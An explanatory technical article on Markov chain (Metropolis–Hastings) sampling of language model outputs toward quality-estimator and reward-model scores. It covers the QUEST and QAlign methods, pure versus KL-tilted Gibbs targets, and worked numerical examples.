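# Sampling from language models toward the scores of external quality estimators and reward models

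## Language models, quality scores and Markov chains

Sampling toward an external score is a way to get better text from a language model without retraining it. The language model proposes complete texts, and a second program, the scorer, gives each a number. In machine translation, the scorer is usually a quality estimator, which predicts how people would rate a translation. For chat assistants and mathematical problems, it is usually a reward model, which predicts which responses people would favour. The procedure compares the score of each new text with that of the current one, then uses a simple random rule to either move to the new text or keep the current one. Over many repetitions, it visits high-scoring texts more often than low-scoring ones, in proportions that a formula fixes in advance.

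The accept-or-reject rule comes from 1950s physics. Researchers have recently applied it to large language models because the probability a model gives a text is a poor guide to the text's quality.

### Probability, one token at a time

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a prompt x, for instance a German sentence with a request to translate it. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the response, then, once that token is in place, for every possible second token, and so on. The probability of a whole response y with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is the product:

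p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|y₁, x) · … · p(yₙ|y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The last token marks the end of the text, so the product includes the probability of stopping there. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A translation of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 1.2%.

*Ancestral sampling* is the simplest way to generate text from the model. It draws one token at a time at random, according to the token's probability given x and the tokens before it, until it draws the end mark. Each response y then appears with probability exactly p(y|x). In practice people often use a sampling temperature τ, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

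Lowering the token temperature τ favours likely tokens but not necessarily likely texts, because a likely first token may have only improbable continuations. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) points out that, in general, no single token temperature reproduces a sharpened distribution over whole texts. Sampling toward a score involves a second temperature, β, which divides the score of a complete text and has no effect on individual tokens.

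### The inadequacy of the mode

Exact search for a translation model's most probable translation, the mode of its distribution, takes too much computation for ordinary use, so translation systems long relied on beam search to approximate it. Beam search extends a handful of the most probable partial translations in parallel and drops the rest. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran exact search on an English–German test set and found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search had been giving decent results only because it failed to find the most probable translations.

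The arithmetic above helps explain this. An empty translation consists of one token, the end mark. If the model assigns a 2% probability to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable than the twenty-token translation at 1.2%, however good the longer one is.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, called this the *inadequacy of the mode* and attributed much of it to the search for a mode rather than to the model. They drew 1,000 ancestral samples per sentence for translation between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. On sentences resembling the training data, the distinct translations among those samples covered on average between 16% and 58% of the total probability. On the separate test sets, they covered 7–9% for German and below 1% for the other two languages. Depending on the language and test set, the empty string appeared among the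 samples for up to a third of the inputs, usually only once in the 1,000. When probability is spread this thinly, the most probable translation is close to arbitrary. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, describe the same problem as distributions too sharply peaked on one hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

The empty translations were partly an artefact of training. According to *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), they almost vanish if one adds machine-made training pairs and drops label smoothing, a technique that shifts some probability away from the correct token. But a ranking problem remains, since in the same experiments the model ordered its own top candidates no better than chance. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that model probability correlates only vaguely with translation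 quality.

Likelihood mostly remains a poor guide to quality in large language models trained in the usual way. Zenn and Geiping tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following. Across different questions, a more probable answer was often more likely to be correct. Among several answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for choosing one, probability did not reliably indicate correctness. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) saw almost no improvement in the match between likelihood and translation quality when they went from 7 to 13 billion parameters. But when they trained a model directly for this match, using about 2,000 source sentences per language direction, its likelihood predicted human ratings better than some dedicated quality estimators did.

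Eikema and Aziz also let an oracle use the reference translation to pick the best of a small set of ancestral samples. In most cases, fewer than 30 samples were enough to match or beat beam search. The samples therefore contain good translations, and the difficulty is recognising them without a reference.

### Scoring a translation without a reference

A quality estimator scores a translation without using a reference translation. The standard example is *CometKiwi*, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) built for a competition. It joins the source sentence and the candidate translation into one input and passes them through a multilingual neural network. A second, small network turns the result into a single number, usually between 0 and 1. CometKiwi was trained on human ratings, first on about 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs, with references still available as an aid,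 and then on further ratings with only the source and the translation as input.

How closely the score tracks human opinion depends a lot on the language pair. For the developers' final combination of six models, the rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.67, ranging from 0.38 for English–Japanese to 0.87 for Romanian–English. The score can also be badly wrong in single cases. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), CometKiwi scored Google Translate highest and the official human translation lowest, contrary to the human rankings. One likely reason is that the official translation added a few explanations for foreign readers that were not in the source.

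We write r(x, y) for the number that a scorer gives to response y for prompt x. A reward model also takes a prompt and a response and returns a number.

### Reranking and its two weaknesses

The simplest use of such a score is reranking, which draws a pool of candidates from the base model (the unmodified language model), scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had bilingual annotators rate English–Japanese translations of 50 text segments and found that reranking raised the ratings. A small model with 3 billion parameters received 46 points with a single draw and 62 with the candidate CometKiwi scored highest out of 1,024. A 72-billion-parameter model improved from 69 to 75, slightly above the human reference at 73.

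But reranking can only choose among texts already in the pool. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) measured how quickly the gains diminish in pools of up to 1,024 candidates. At 128 candidates, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of the improvement that the full pool offered, while the rest were still improving. Each candidate is drawn independently from the same distribution, so finding a good one doesn't help to find a better one. Faria and colleagues cite Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, who spliced candidates together and obtained many good translations that the model was unlikely to produce on its own, even in a very large pool.

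The other weakness is that the highest score may belong to a text that exploits a flaw in the scorer. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) reranked up to 200 candidates with COMET-QE, an older metric related to CometKiwi. In all four test settings, the translations improved according to COMET, a closely related metric that, unlike COMET-QE, uses reference translations, but human raters scored them lower than plain beam search, though only barely in one setting. The largest drop was for English–Russian, from 3.62 to 3.25 on a five-point scale, and critical errors there rose from 49 to 80. Human raters scored translations above beam search when the reranker combined several estimators, with weights tuned on separate data.

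Tan and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem in English–Icelandic translation, which their models did badly. Many outputs mixed in irrelevant languages such as Chinese. As the pool grew, scores on the neural quality metrics rose steadily, while scores based on overlap with a reference translation fell for most model sizes. Checking the result with a different metric only partly solves the problem. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, found that once a metric has helped to select translations, its scores for them become distorted relative to human judgement, as do the scores of other metrics that correlate with it.

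Sampling addresses the first weakness directly because it builds new candidates from ones that already score well. At best, it lessens the second, because a text that the scorer overrates becomes one of many that the sampler visits, whereas reranking would have returned it as the only output. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make such texts more frequent.

### Markov chains

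A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states in steps, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. These probabilities are the chain's *transition probabilities*.

Suppose there are just two states, translation A and translation B. From A, the chain moves to B with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays. The probability of finding the chain at A develops like this:

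| Steps taken | Chain started at A | Chain started at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.804 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 0.752 | 0.745 |

Both columns approach 0.75, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. The distribution with 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B is the chain's *stationary distribution*, meaning that one more step leaves it unchanged: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The three-to-one ratio also matches the average time the chain stays in each state before leaving, which is ten steps at A and three and a third at B.

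Some chains never converge. If both moves had probability 1, the chain would alternate between A and B forever, and its starting state would determine its state at every later step.

### A chain whose states are whole texts

The example started from transition probabilities and worked out the stationary distribution. To sample toward a score, we instead start from the distribution we want, which the scores determine, and construct transitions that have it as their stationary distribution.

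Suppose there are only two texts, A and B, and the scores imply that A should come up three times as often as B. At each step, the chain proposes switching to the other text. It always accepts a move from B to A, but accepts a move from A to B with probability 1/3. In the long run, it spends three quarters of its steps at A.

Real text has endlessly many possible states, and a random change to a random word nearly always makes a sentence worse. The base model therefore proposes the moves, and the score controls how long the chain stays at each text. In QUEST, a move keeps the current translation up to a random cut and has the base model write a new ending. The scorer then rates the complete translation. If the acceptance rule accepts it, it becomes the current text. Otherwise, the chain keeps the old text and counts it again. The target distribution can weight each text by exp(r/β), which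 depends only on the score, or by that factor times the base model's own probability p(y|x).

Sampling involves two random processes, one inside the other. Within a move, the base model generates tokens from left to right by the usual ancestral sampling, without using the scorer. The outer process is a Markov chain whose states are complete texts, and one step of it may involve dozens of tokens. The score has to be applied in the outer process because an estimator such as CometKiwi rates finished translations. Drawing token by token from the score-based distribution would require knowing, at every token, how well all possible continuations would eventually score, and there are too many to enumerate.

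A chain also differs from reranking in that it yields a collection of texts, with repeats. Faria and colleagues consider this an advantage in translation, where a sentence usually has many valid renderings.

### Origins

Metropolis and colleagues devised the accept-or-reject rule in 1953 to simulate interacting particles, whose arrangements become exponentially less probable as their energy rises. The same formula applies when a high score replaces a low energy. In 1970 Hastings extended the rule to proposals that move from state A to state B more often than from B to A. Sampling with a language model's proposals requires this extension, since the model proposes some texts far more often than others.

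Text samplers of this type appeared from 2018 on, in work by Miao and colleagues among others, and typically changed a sentence one word at a time. QUEST, which Faria and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, instead regenerates the ending of the text and scores the result with CometKiwi, a quality estimator. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) replaced the quality estimator with reward models and applied the same Markov chain, under the name QAlign, to mathematics, factual questions and instruction-following.

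## The target: a Gibbs distribution built from a score

A Markov chain sampler needs a target distribution over texts to converge to, which must be chosen before the chain runs. Two choices are common, and they differ in whether they include the base model's probabilities.

The *pure Gibbs target* depends on the score alone:

g(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(r(x, y′)/β)

The *tilted target* also multiplies by the probability that the base model gives the text:

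h(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y′|x) · exp(r(x, y′)/β)

Both sums run over every possible response y′. The *normalising constant* Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and its value differs between the two targets.

Suppose a sentence has exactly three possible translations, A, B and C, and β is 1. The base model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scorer gives them 0, 1 and 2, so the least likely translation has the highest score. Under the pure target, the weights exp(r) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Under the tilted target, the weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which add up to 2.15 and give probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. B is now slightly more probable than C, because C's extra point multiplies its weight by only 2.72, while its base probability is three times smaller.

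The tilted target is also a Gibbs distribution. Faria and colleagues note that it results from replacing r/β in the exponent with r/β + log p(y|x). *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) used the same form. It combined a fixed language model with a second network trained to bring their product closer to real text. If the score is log p(y|x), the tilted target becomes a power of the base model's distribution. This is the sharpened distribution over whole texts, which no single token temperature reproduces.

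### The role of β

Dividing one text's probability by another's cancels Z. Under the pure target, the ratio for two texts is exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). Under the tilted target, it is the same factor times the ratio of their base probabilities. Only differences in score matter, so adding 10 to every score changes neither distribution. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the scores.

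Faria and colleagues, for instance, convert the estimator's rating s, a number between 0 and 1, to log(s/(1 − s)) and cap the extremes. The conversion stretches differences near both ends of the scale. A translation rated 0.9 then has 2.25 times the weight of one rated 0.8 when β = 1, and about 3,300 times the weight when β = 0.1. Their experiments used values of β from 0.01 to 1, so the targets at the two ends of that range were very different.

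For the three translations, β has this effect:

| β | Pure target (A, B, C) | Tilted target (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| toward 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.33, 0.13 |
| toward infinity | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

As β goes to zero, both targets put all their probability on the highest-scoring text. If several texts tie for the top score, the pure target splits the probability equally among them, while the tilted target splits it in proportion to their base probabilities. As β goes to infinity, the score stops mattering, so the tilted target returns to the base model and the pure target becomes uniform over all texts. A uniform distribution is useless for generating text because almost every string of tokens is gibberish.

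### The obstacle to sampling token by token

Ancestral sampling would draw exactly from either target if one could compute the target's next-token probabilities. These probabilities exist because, as the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) prove, any distribution over finite strings has an equivalent token-by-token form. The probability of a token after a given prefix is the total probability of all texts that start with the prefix followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that start with the prefix.

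Suppose B and C start with the same word and A starts with a different one. The base model gives A's first word a probability of 0.60. The tilted target gives it only 0.28, and gives the word that B and C share 0.38 + 0.34 = 0.72. The scores reverse the preference for the first word, but they can't be assigned until the translations are complete.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives the general rule for the tilted target. The base model's probability for each token is multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the text after that token, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, this average is 1 after A's word and 3.89 after the shared word, so rescaling 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 3.89 gives 0.28 and 0.72 again. The average is easy to compute for three translations, but real text has too many possible endings,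 and each candidate token at each position needs a new average. This problem is worse for the pure target, because its sums weight all endings by score alone and the base model's samples do not represent them.

So the difficulty is computational. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that each way of scoring whole texts matches one token-by-token model, and gives a recursion over partial texts that leads from one to the other. Evaluating that recursion can still take a lot of computation. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020) proves that for some distributions no standard language model can get the next-token probabilities right, however much data and computation go into training it, unless its parameters grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

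One can train a network to estimate the averages, but small errors may add up. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the estimate for every partial text is off by at most a factor of 1 + ε, yet the distance between the resulting distribution and the target grows with the square root of the text's length until it is close to its maximum.

A Markov chain over complete texts needs none of these averages. Its acceptance rule compares two finished texts, and Z cancels from the comparison.

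### The tilted target as the solution to a trade-off

People who train chat models want the distribution that gives the highest scores without straying too far from the base model. The tilted form is the exact solution to that problem.

The usual measure of straying is the KL divergence. For a distribution q over responses, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

This is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. (The prompt x is the same throughout, so the formulas here leave it out.) The quantity to maximise is the expected score minus β times the divergence:

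J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β · KL(q‖p)

The definition of the tilted target h makes it possible to write the score as r(y) = β log(h(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Put this into J, and the terms with p cancel:

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖h)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals h. The tilted target is therefore the unique maximiser, provided that Z is finite, a condition that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states explicitly. The identity also shows that an imperfect sampler with distribution q falls short of the maximum of J by exactly β times the divergence of q from the target.

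Here are four distributions over the three translations, with β = 1:

| Distribution | Expected score | KL from base model | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Tilted target | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Pure target | 1.58 | 1.04 | 0.54 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

The pure target's expected score is half a point higher than the tilted target's, but its divergence is more than three times as large. It maximises a different objective, the expected score plus β times the entropy of q (a measure of how evenly q spreads its probability). According to a short lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), −KL(q‖p) equals this entropy plus the average of log p(y) under q. If p is uniform over a finite set of texts, that average is constant, so the pure target is the tilted target for a base model that treats all texts as equally likely.

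Without any divergence term, the best distribution puts all its probability on C. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. The paper argues that collapse would be a fault even with a perfect score, since a language model that can produce only one text has lost its variety and any measure of its own uncertainty. It concedes that in translation one might care only about the single best output, but points out that knowing the whole distribution often helps in finding good outputs.

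The divergence term prevents collapse only in the narrow sense that every text with some base probability keeps some probability under the tilted target. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* bases its guarantee against collapse on this property. But at β = 0.2, translation C already has 98% of the probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the target tends to concentrate under common settings, including a small β and equal scores for all correct answers. If B and C had the same score, for example, B would stay three times as probable as C at every β, because equal scores cannot lift a rare correct answer above a common one.

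The tilted target may also explain why the expected reward of a chat model rises roughly linearly with the square root of its divergence from the starting model during training. Korbak and colleagues cite this finding from Bai and colleagues and say that their own theory does not yet explain it. If the scores of the base model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average score by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. Real scores follow a bell curve only approximately and training does not reach the target exactly, but the square-root pattern is the same.

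### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted target as the result of updating a belief. The base model is the prior, which gives the probability of each response before anyone has judged it. The evidence is that the response is good, and exp(r/β) serves as the likelihood, the probability of that verdict given the text. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the overall probability of the evidence, here Z, to give the tilted target as the posterior.

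A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so in the derivation by Korbak and colleagues all scores are zero or negative. This does not rule out scores that have a maximum, because one can subtract the maximum from all of them. The scores 0, 1 and 2 become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods become 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If we drew translations from the base model and kept each with a probability equal to its likelihood, we would keep about 29% of them, and A, B and C would have shares of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 among those kept.

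How literally the weight can be read as a likelihood depends on the score. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the tilted target is then exactly the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A quality estimator's output and an arbitrary β have no such probabilistic meaning, so for translation the likelihood is a modelling choice. The exponential is the standard way to turn a score into a weight, but there are others. For example, a weight of 0 or 1 removes forbidden texts and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

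The more useful part of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing the target from reaching it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty adjusts a model's parameters until the model approximates the posterior, while Markov chains draw samples from the same posterior without changing the model. As Faria and Smith point out, a trained model has to serve all prompts at once and loses some accuracy on each, whereas a chain uses its computation on the prompt at hand. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the equivalence to commercial models, which it cannot train because their parameters are not public. Instead, it uses sampling to approximate a posterior over an agent's whole sequence of steps, for example on a shopping website. The separation also distinguishes two failures: a sampler may not reach its target, or it may reach a target built from a bad score. Running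 the chain for longer helps only with the first.

### Too many strings

The pure target has a defect that three translations cannot reveal. Over strings of unlimited length it often does not exist.

If a score never falls below zero, every string of tokens has a weight of at least 1, and because there are infinitely many strings, Z is infinite. Any other lower limit on the score leads to the same result, because infinitely many copies of a small positive number still add up to infinity. Faria and colleagues define the possible translations as all finite strings over the vocabulary and bound their scores above and below, so their formula for the pure target, taken literally, does not define a distribution. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* calls a scoring function normalisable if Z is finite. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the score would have to fall by more than about 10.8β for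 each additional token to offset the growing number of strings, and the scores from ordinary quality estimators do not fall this way.

The tilted target avoids this problem. The base model's probabilities add up to one, so Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses, which is finite whenever the scores have an upper limit.

Z can be finite and still be impossible to compute. In *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*, Lin and McCarthy (2022) give strings of zeros and ones weights that sum to 1, then add a bonus to any string that records a complete run of a certain program. Checking a single string is quick, but Z is larger than 1 only if the program eventually stops, and no general method can decide that for every program. Limiting the length of the strings makes Z computable in principle, but for expressive scoring functions, even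 approximating it is generally impractical unless the strings are very short. Chains are unaffected because they never compute Z.

A length limit makes the pure target well defined, but it doesn't make it sensible. With a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and texts of exactly 40 tokens, the sizes in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, there are about 10¹⁸⁸ possible strings. This example assumes scores between −4.6 and 4.6, the range that the conversion by Faria and colleagues produces when ratings stay between 0.01 and 0.99, the limits in one of their experiments. It also assumes, generously to the method, that 10²⁰ strings are good translations with the top score and that every other string has the bottom score.

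With β = 1, a good translation has about 10⁴ times the weight of a nonsense string. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 10⁴⁰. All the good translations together then have the weight of 10⁶⁰ nonsense strings, but there are 10¹⁸⁸ nonsense strings, so the probability of drawing a good translation is around 10⁻¹²⁸. The good translations outweigh the nonsense strings in total only when β is below about 0.024.

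Even that depends on the scorer being right about every nonsense string. Suppose it mistakenly gives the top score to one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Then 10⁸⁸ nonsense strings tie with 10²⁰ good translations, and no β can separate texts with equal scores. No one could expect an error rate anywhere near this low from an estimator trained on human-rated translations, since its training data contain nothing like random strings of tokens.

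Under the tilted target, the number of nonsense strings doesn't matter, because together they share whatever probability the base model gives to nonsense. If the base model produces nonsense one time in a million and a top-scoring translation 1% of the time, those translations outweigh the nonsense by 10,000 to one at any β, even if every nonsense string also gets the top score.

In practice, a chain with the pure target rarely encounters nonsense, because its proposals come from the base model. If one proposal in a million is nonsense, about one in 8,000 runs of 128 steps, the length Faria and colleagues used, will contain any. They also generated proposals at a token temperature of 0.8, which makes unlikely tokens rarer still. But this protects only short runs. The acceptance rule for the pure target has to compensate for the base model's probabilities, so it favours texts that the model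 seldom proposes. Unless β is very small, the chain may well accept a nonsense string despite its low score and then stay there for a long time.

A toy experiment by Faria and colleagues shows how far a practical run can be from the literal formula. They had GPT-2, a small language model, summarise 128 Reddit posts and scored each summary only on its length, with 7 or 8 tokens scoring best. The chain found high-scoring summaries, and their scores came closer to the reference distribution than those of ordinary samples. But each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by about 50,000, while the best and worst scores differed by only about 2.5. With a limit of 50 tokens, the literal formula applied over all strings would therefore put almost all the probability on 50-token gibberish for any β above roughly 0.005.

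A short run samples from a distribution closer to the pure target restricted to texts that the base model is likely to generate. Among those texts, the base model's probabilities have less influence as the chain progresses, and a less common phrasing can become as frequent as a common one with the same score. The limits of this set depend on the starting text, the token temperature and the number of steps, so no formula gives the resulting distribution in advance, and a longer run is not necessarily better. With the tilted target, more steps bring the chain closer to a distribution in which nonsense stays rare. The two targets may produce similar samples over short runs, which would fit the similar translation quality that Faria and colleagues obtained with them.

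## The sampler: regenerate an ending, then accept or reject

QUEST uses the same kind of move for the pure and the tilted target. Only the formula for the acceptance probability differs.

### One step of the chain

Faria and colleagues start the chain from an ordinary sample of the base model. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a cut position i between 1 and n, where n is the number of tokens in the current text y. Every position has the same probability, 1/n.
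2. Keep the tokens before position i and let the base model continue from them until it draws the end mark. This gives a new text y′ with n′ tokens.
3. Score y′.
4. Compute the acceptance probability α and draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no larger than α, y′ becomes the current text. Otherwise y stays the current text and counts once more.

Suppose the current translation of a German sentence is "The train has a delay." If each word, the full stop and the end mark count as one token each, the text has seven tokens. A cut at position 3 keeps "The train", and the base model might continue with "is late.", giving a six-token text. A cut at position 1 keeps nothing, so the proposal is a fresh sample. A cut at position 7 replaces only the end mark, and the base model will nearly always write it again.

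### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

Write π for the target distribution, whichever it is, and q(y′|y) for the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. The acceptance probability is

α(y → y′) = min{1, π(y′) q(y|y′) / (π(y) q(y′|y))}

The ratio π(y′)/π(y) favours moves to texts that are more probable under the target. The ratio q(y|y′)/q(y′|y) corrects for moves that are proposed more often in one direction than in the other. If the base model turns y into y′ ten times as often as it turns y′ into y, this ratio is 1/10, which keeps y′ from being favoured just because the base model proposes it often.

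Both targets have the form π(y) = w(y)/Z, a weight divided by the normalising constant. The acceptance rule uses π only through the ratio π(y′)/π(y), which equals w(y′)/w(y) because Z cancels.

It takes only a few lines to show that this rule gives the chain the right stationary distribution. For two different texts, the probability of moving from y to y′ in one step is P(y → y′) = q(y′|y) α(y → y′). Multiplying by π(y) and moving it inside the minimum gives

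π(y) P(y → y′) = min{π(y) q(y′|y), π(y′) q(y|y′)}

The right-hand side stays the same if y and y′ trade places, so the left-hand side must too:

π(y) P(y → y′) = π(y′) P(y′ → y)

This property is *detailed balance*. A chain that has reached π moves from y to y′ exactly as often as from y′ to y, for every pair of texts. Now add up both sides over all y:

Σ π(y) P(y → y′) = π(y′) Σ P(y′ → y) = π(y′)

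The last sum is 1 because it adds the probabilities of every possible move from y′, including staying there. One more step therefore leaves π unchanged, which means π is stationary.

This argument must include the probability of staying at the same text. Faria and colleagues write the transition probability as q times α, which is correct for moves between different texts but leaves out the steps that end in a rejection. Without those steps, the probabilities add up to less than 1 and the last equality in the proof does not hold.

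For the chain to converge to π from any starting text, π must be stationary, and the chain must also be able to reach every text and not run in a fixed cycle. A cut at position 1 can produce any text that the base model can write, and the chain can't get locked into a cycle because it sometimes stays where it is. The chain therefore converges to π, but this argument doesn't establish how many steps it needs.

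### The acceptance probability for each target

A move consists of drawing a cut and then writing an ending, so its probability is the product of the two:

- from y to y′: (1/n) · p(new ending | prefix)
- from y′ back to y: (1/n′) · p(old ending | prefix)

The prefix is the prompt together with the kept tokens. The base model's probability for a whole text is its probability for the kept tokens times its probability for the ending, and both texts have the same kept tokens. Under the tilted target, the ratio of the two texts is therefore

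h(y′)/h(y) = exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · p(new ending | prefix) / p(old ending | prefix)

The ratio of the proposal probabilities, back over forth, is

p(old ending | prefix) / p(new ending | prefix) · n/n′

On multiplying the two, all the model probabilities cancel:

**Tilted target:** α = min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · n/n′}

Under the pure target, the ratio g(y′)/g(y) contains only the scores, so there is nothing to cancel the model probabilities in the proposal:

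**Pure target:** α = min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · p(old ending | prefix) / p(new ending | prefix) · n/n′}

Under the tilted target, a text's probability is proportional to its base-model probability times a factor for the score. The base model already proposes texts in proportion to its probabilities, so those probabilities cancel and the acceptance rule only has to account for the score factor. The pure target leaves out the base model's probabilities, so its acceptance rule has to correct for their effect on the proposals.

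In the train example, suppose the quality estimator scores the old translation 0.8 and the new one 0.9. On the log-odds scale that Faria and colleagues use, with β = 1, the new translation's weight is 2.25 times the old one's. The length ratio is 7/6, so the tilted rule gives 2.25 × 7/6 = 2.63, and the chain always accepts the new translation. The reverse move would be accepted with probability 1/2.63, or 38%. For the pure target, suppose that after "The train" the base model gives "is late." a probability of 0.2 and "has a delay." a probability of 0.05. The new ending is four times as likely to be proposed, so the rule divides 2.63 by four, and the chain accepts the better translation 66% of the time.

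### What the base model has to provide

The tilted rule uses two scores and two lengths but no token probabilities, so the base model can be a black box as long as it can continue a partial response. Faria and Smith point out that this makes the method usable with commercial models whose parameters are private, though they ran their own experiments on open models. A service that takes only a prompt and always begins a new answer doesn't qualify, because it would allow cuts only at position 1.

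The scorer can be just as opaque. The example that comes with Faria and colleagues' software uses a small sentiment classifier to score replies to a hostile social media comment.

For the pure target, the service must also report the probability of each token. A model running on one's own hardware already computes these probabilities as it generates text. The program only has to store them for the current text to look up the old ending's probability for any cut.

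### The length ratio and the cut position

The factor n/n′ comes entirely from drawing the cut uniformly. A text with 10 tokens has 10 possible cuts, each with probability 1/10. If a cut at position 5 leads to a text with 20 tokens, returning requires a cut at the same position, which now has probability 1/20. The cut is twice as likely in the shorter text as in the longer one, so the rule halves the acceptance ratio for the move to the longer text. A different way of drawing cuts would replace n/n′ with the probability of cutting at position i in the new text divided by that probability in the old text.

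Without the factor, the chain still converges, but to a distribution proportional to the length of the text times its intended probability. A response of 400 tokens would then come up twice as often as it should relative to one of 200 tokens. The error is small for translations of one sentence, which have similar lengths, but it could be large for chat responses, where it would add to any bias toward long answers in the reward model.

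Lengths also have to include the end mark. The base model may stop immediately after the kept tokens, leaving the end mark as the only token in the new ending. If the end mark weren't counted, the new text would then have no position i, and the sampler could not make the return move.

The derivation above used the probability of a move with one particular cut, although several cuts can lead to the same text. For example, "The train is late." can arise from "The train has a delay." with a cut at position 3, at position 2 if the base model writes "train" again, or at position 1 if it writes "The train" again. The full probability q(y′|y) is the sum over all three cuts, but the acceptance rule does not need this sum.

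It need not, because detailed balance holds for each cut separately. Suppose we replace q in the acceptance rule with qᵢ(y′|y), the probability of drawing cut i and then arriving at y′. The earlier proof then shows that moves from y to y′ with cut i are as frequent as moves from y′ to y with the same cut. Since this is true for every cut, it is also true for the total. In this sampler, the two approaches give the same α. The ratio of the two endings' probabilities equals the ratio of the whole texts' probabilities, whichever shared prefix we divide out, so α doesn't depend on the cut.

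### When the probabilities do not cancel

The cancellation requires the proposals to come from exactly the distribution that appears in the tilted target. Suppose that they come from another distribution, s, while the target still contains p. The rule is then

α = min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · [p(new ending) s(old ending)] / [p(old ending) s(new ending)] · n/n′}

where all four probabilities are conditional on the prefix. Computing it takes the token probabilities from both distributions.

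The most common reason for such a mismatch is the token temperature τ. A model at τ = 0.8 is a different distribution from the same model at τ = 1, so sampling at 0.8 with the short rule changes the target. The derivation holds for any distribution that generates text from left to right, so the chain converges to s(y|x) exp(r/β), suitably normalised, where s, the model at the lower temperature, replaces the original base model.

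For example, suppose the three translations A, B and C from the earlier example differ in a single token, with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, β = 1 and the short rule, the chain converges to 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11 instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so C, the best translation, loses two thirds of its probability.

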